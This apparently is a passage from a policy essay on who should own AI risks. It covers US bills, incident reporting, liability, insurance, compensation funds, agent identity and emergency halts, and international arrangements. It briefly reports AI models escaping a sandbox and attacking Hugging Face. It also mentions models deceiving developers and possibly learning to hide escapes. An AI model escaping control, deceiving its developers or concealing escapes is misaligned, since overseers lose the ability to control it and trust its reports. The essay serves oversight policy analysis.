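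American senators have proposed new bodies for AI since at least 2023, when Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called for an independent agency to license advanced models. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced as S. 5061 on 21 July, would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the main civilian cybersecurity agency, would choose members, and the board would also include outside experts. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors for the bill.

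The bill's definition of a frontier model includes systems that combine several models, so the board could study at least some interaction risks. But the board would design tests and recommend good practice, with no power to issue orders. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day. This requirement wouldn't cover a research model that its developer never meant to release, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

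The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create a stronger owner. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), members of both parties introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Its main new power, according to the Canary Institute commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that a catastrophe is imminent. The suspension could last 45 days at first and then 90. A catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day.

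The bill would settle who can stop the most dangerous models. It would do less about smaller harms, and probably nothing about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face unless the Secretary took it as a sign of something much worse. The bill would not require the Secretary to act on a warning. Only the outside evaluators of the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to refer dangers to the Secretary. The bill also provides no money for the office that would run the system.

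The main objection to a residual body is that it will have either too little power over other agencies or so much that they have an excuse to hand it anything difficult. With too little, it may end up like the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, which can advise its members but not make them change their rules. A deadline would help with the second problem. The body could have, say, six months to find another owner for a risk, after which it would have to deal with the risk itself or explain publicly why not.

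### Incident reports and an investigation board

Other proposals would begin by collecting information. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national hub to which AI laboratories could voluntarily report failures, security breaches and newly discovered dangers. Several versions of this idea are now before Congress.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would make reporting compulsory for models that the Commerce Department designates as risky enough, according to the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) dates the bill to 25 June, before the July break-ins. Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 9333* describes a bill for voluntary reports of AI flaws, which the bill defines to include accidents and misuse as well as technical weaknesses.

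| Bill | Reporting | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Compulsory, within 72 hours | Commerce Department |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Compulsory for designated models | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | Voluntary | NIST, with CISA |
| Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) | Voluntary | NIST, with CISA |

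All four bills would send reports to the Commerce Department, since NIST is part of it. They differ mainly in whether companies would have to report.

The FRONTIER Act might have made the biggest difference in 2026. It would require developers to report the theft of a model's weights, a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to make it do so, and loss of control over a model, even if nobody is harmed. In its commentary, the Canary Institute interprets loss of control to include any escape from a sandbox. Under that interpretation, OpenAI would have had to report to the government in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill doesn't say this explicitly, and the institute urges Congress to make it explicit.

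The bill would override the incident-reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois. If a court later struck down the federal reporting duty, the ban on state rules could remain in force, leaving no reporting duty at either level.

Warner's voluntary system would file all reports about one incident under a single identifier, whoever sent them. This suits interaction risks because two companies that each saw half of a failure, like the buyer and supplier in the coffee example, might discover they were describing the same event. But each would first have to suspect that something had gone wrong.

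Someone also needs to follow up on reports. The FRONTIER Act requires only basic facts about an incident and gives the government no power to demand more documents. American aviation separates reporting from investigation. Pilots and others send confidential reports to one office, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can compel people to hand over evidence. The NTSB makes recommendations but can't order an airline to change anything. The Transportation Department has 90 days to answer recommendations addressed to it. Courts may not use the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which helps the board focus on causes instead of blame.

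The United States briefly had a similar board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It began work in 2022 and in 2024 published a well-regarded investigation of an intrusion at Microsoft. It rested on an executive order rather than a statute and could not compel evidence. In January 2025 the government dissolved it by memo while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon attacks on telephone companies. An AI board meant to last should therefore be established by statute.

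AI companies may object that reports will expose them to lawsuits and so discourage them from looking hard for problems. Aviation addresses this by usually not disciplining people who promptly report their own near misses. A harder problem is that fewer reports won't necessarily mean fewer escapes. If developers train models on the escapes they detect, the models may behave better or may hide their escapes better, and the number of reports would fall either way.

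An investigation board would be responsible for explaining failures, but not for the risk itself. Such boards work in aviation because a separate regulator can turn their findings into rules, but AI agents from different companies have no such regulator.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had left House committees but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them, which may be the FRONTIER Act, would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

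### Joint liability and compulsory insurance

Legislators could also leave prevention to the companies and make sure somebody pays for the damage. In the insulin example, none of the three companies was clearly careless, but under joint liability without fault, the patient could still claim the whole loss from any of them. The three would divide it among themselves, which would give them a good reason to test their agents together and keep matching logs.

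One objection is that the richest company will pay for everyone else's mistakes, so large firms may refuse to deal with small ones. Contracts can reduce this risk by fixing each company's share in advance. A small supplier may still be unable to pay its share, which is one reason to make insurance compulsory.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, combines several of these ideas in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would hold developers of advanced AI liable without proof of carelessness and require them to carry insurance. Since no company could pay for a catastrophe, he would also let courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for some of the risk before a catastrophe happens.

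Compulsory insurance works only if someone will sell it, and some insurers are trying to exclude AI risks that could hit many customers at once. American nuclear operators solved a similar problem with a pool. Each power station buys $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more, operators contribute up to about $165 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants, and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 the industry created its own inspection body. Operators can afford the arrangement because about 95 reactors share the cost. If five AI developers had to raise the same sum, each would owe about $3.2 billion.

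### Orphan shares under Superfund

Insurance doesn't help when the responsible company has disappeared. The US Superfund law of 1980 addresses this problem for the cleanup of toxic waste sites. Owners of a site, companies that sent waste there and some of the firms that carried it can each be liable for the whole cleanup, even if they broke no rule at the time. The share owed by a bankrupt or vanished polluter is called an orphan share. The solvent polluters normally pay it, and if there are none, a federal fund pays.

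Suppose a cleanup costs $90 million, and EPA's own past costs and supervision add $10 million. Companies A, B and C caused 50%, 20% and 30% of the pollution, and C no longer exists. C's orphan share is $30 million, and A and B could have to pay the full $100 million. Since 1996, EPA has been willing to absorb part of the orphan share if the remaining companies agree to do the work. Its guidance limits this to the smallest of three amounts:

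- the orphan share itself, here $30 million
- EPA's unpaid past costs and future supervision costs, here $10 million
- a quarter of the cost of the cleanup, here $22.5 million

EPA would therefore give up at most $10 million. A and B would still pay $90 million between them, which is $20 million more than their own shares.

Courts can also limit what a solvent company owes. In a 2009 case about a California site, the company that had spilled farm chemicals was out of business, and two railways had owned part of the land. The trial judge multiplied the railways' share of the area (19%) by their share of the time (45%) and by the share of the contamination from chemicals spilled on their land (about two-thirds), which gave about 6%. He raised the railways' share to 9% to allow for errors. The Supreme Court accepted the calculation and released Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals,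 so the other 91% fell to the federal and state governments.

The fund originally got most of its money from taxes on oil and chemicals, and later also from a tax on large companies' income. Congress let the taxes lapse at the end of 1995. The balance fell from $3.8 billion in 1996 to almost nothing by 2003, and ordinary taxpayers took over the funding. The chemical taxes resumed in 2022 and the oil tax, at 16.4 cents a barrel, in 2023.

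Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner proposed a fund of this kind for AI in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Ordinary liability would apply wherever a victim can identify the system responsible. The fund, financed by the industry, would cover harm from interconnected systems when nobody can trace the harm to one of them. A government could finance such a fund with a charge on the computing power used to train models. Developers would then pay even when a version of their model that someone else had fine-tuned caused the harm, much as oil companies paid the Superfund tax regardless of who had dumped the waste.

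Careful developers will object that they would be paying for careless ones, and that a fund gives everyone less reason to be careful. The fund could address both objections by suing any responsible company it finds and charging more to those with worse records. But litigation can be expensive. In a 1992 RAND study, Jan Paul Acton and Lloyd Dixon found that lawyers and other transaction costs made up 88% of what insurers spent on Superfund claims, compared with 21% of spending by very large industrial firms.

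Harm from AI would be harder to prove than contamination by a chemical, which tests can find in soil long after the company that made it has closed. A woman shown in a fake picture can show that she was harmed, but motorists could hardly prove how much interacting algorithms added to the price of petrol. A fund would therefore suit injuries to identifiable people much better than small losses spread over millions of customers. It would also only compensate victims, rather than help prevent harm, unless it inspected its members as the nuclear industry does.

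### Agent identity and emergency halts

Reid and colleagues think agents on the open internet need public infrastructure that no company has reason to build alone. Under one design, each person could get only one root credential and would have to link every agent they ran to it. A reputation system would then count eighty good reviews from one person's agents as a single opinion. Publishers of software tools could also sign each release so agents could check where a tool came from before using it.

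Credentials are difficult to revoke, so current systems make them expire quickly. That works for an agent that books one flight but is awkward for one that runs for months. The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the US government began in February 2026, could produce common technical rules, but someone would still have to issue the credentials and pay for the service.

The main objection is surveillance, because a system that links every agent to a person could become a record of everything people do online. But a credential could show only that someone is accountable for the agent, and the issuer could identify that person when a court ordered it. The American share-trading record already tracks customers by code. Stolen credentials would still be a problem, since a criminal's agents would appear to belong to someone respectable.

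Platform operators need to agree on emergency halts in advance because a harmful instruction could spread among agents faster than operators could negotiate a response. If 100 agents pick up the instruction and the number doubles every ten minutes, 6,400 will have it after an hour. After three hours the number would exceed 26 million, if that many agents were available to infect. Operators would have to agree on what triggers a halt and build it into their software, as with the trading halts introduced after the 2010 crash.

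Operators would also want legal protection before they stopped other people's business. A 2015 US law protected companies that shared information about cyber threats, and a similar law could protect an operator that halted agents in good faith under published rules. Businesses that lost money because of a false alarm would reasonably ask who compensates them. A halt limited to agents that use one compromised tool would cause much less damage than one that stopped everything.

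### International arrangements

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That is a very short time compared with the twelve years European governments took to get from the first public warning about acid rain to a convention.

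Smaller groups can move faster. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Supporters can point out that the sulphur agreements also began with a small group of willing countries, though those countries could at least measure sulphur from non-members in their own rain gauges.

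The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A channel can carry a warning quickly, but it doesn't require anyone to send one or ensure that the recipient can act on it. If Chinese officials found a dangerous flaw in Kimi and told Washington, no American agency would be responsible for finding out which products contained the flaw.

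An agreement on nuclear accidents went further. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, and workers at a Swedish power station were among the first abroad to notice the radiation. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a country to notify any others that its accident could affect. An equivalent for AI would need to define an accident in a way that lets governments recognise one. Nuclear fallout is easy to measure, whereas Hugging Face detected a break-in but could not tell whose agents were responsible.

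The World Internet Conference suggests more modest steps, including common fields for incident reports, named contacts in each country, response deadlines and joint exercises. These would be useful even without a treaty, and they would reveal where responsibility is unassigned, because a country that can't name a contact probably has nobody in charge.

Having too many forums could recreate the regulatory commons at the international level, because each forum might expect another to deal with incidents. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and later that month 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization.

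### The case against a single owner

Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career arguing against the assumption that shared problems need one authority. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared neighbourhoods in and around Indianapolis, some served by the large city police force and others by small independent ones. The small forces generally served residents as well or better. Later work on 80 metropolitan areas suggested that small forces were suited to patrols, and larger, shared units to crime laboratories and radio dispatch. She called arrangements with many centres of authority "polycentric".

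Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation in *Governing the Commons* (1990) found that users could often manage a shared resource without a government or private owners. But the successful groups knew who belonged to them, watched one another and punished people who broke the rules. In a 2009 paper on climate change, she acknowledged that polycentric systems, which have many centers of authority, could suffer from free riding and inconsistent policies.

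Ostrom's argument is persuasive for AI because a hospital, a bank and an online marketplace need different rules for their agents. But agents on the open internet don't meet her conditions, since nobody knows who belongs to the group and a misbehaving agent can return under a new name. Her work therefore supports building shared identity systems more than it supports doing nothing.

If a single body owned these risks, lobbyists would also have only one body to influence. The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, both collected revenue from offshore oil and supervised drilling safety. The government split it up after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill because one task had interfered with the other. An AI body inside the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, could face the same conflict. Warner's bill would put experts from AI companies on its board, though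 they would have to disclose their interests and stay out of decisions that benefited their employers. A Supreme Court decision in June 2026 also ended legal protections against dismissing agency officials, so even a formally independent owner might change course with each president.

Others think existing agencies have the authority they need but lack staff. In April 2023, four American agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, said in a joint statement that their existing powers covered automated systems. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said there was no AI exemption from the laws on the books. On this view, a new body would compete with existing agencies for the same few experts, and Congress would do better to pay for more investigators. The FTC has fewer employees than it had in 1980, when it had about 1,700.

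This argument is persuasive for fraud, discrimination and misleading advertising, where the FTC and other agencies have clear duties but too few staff. It is much less persuasive for the break-ins of July 2026, because no agency was responsible for checking a developer's sandbox.
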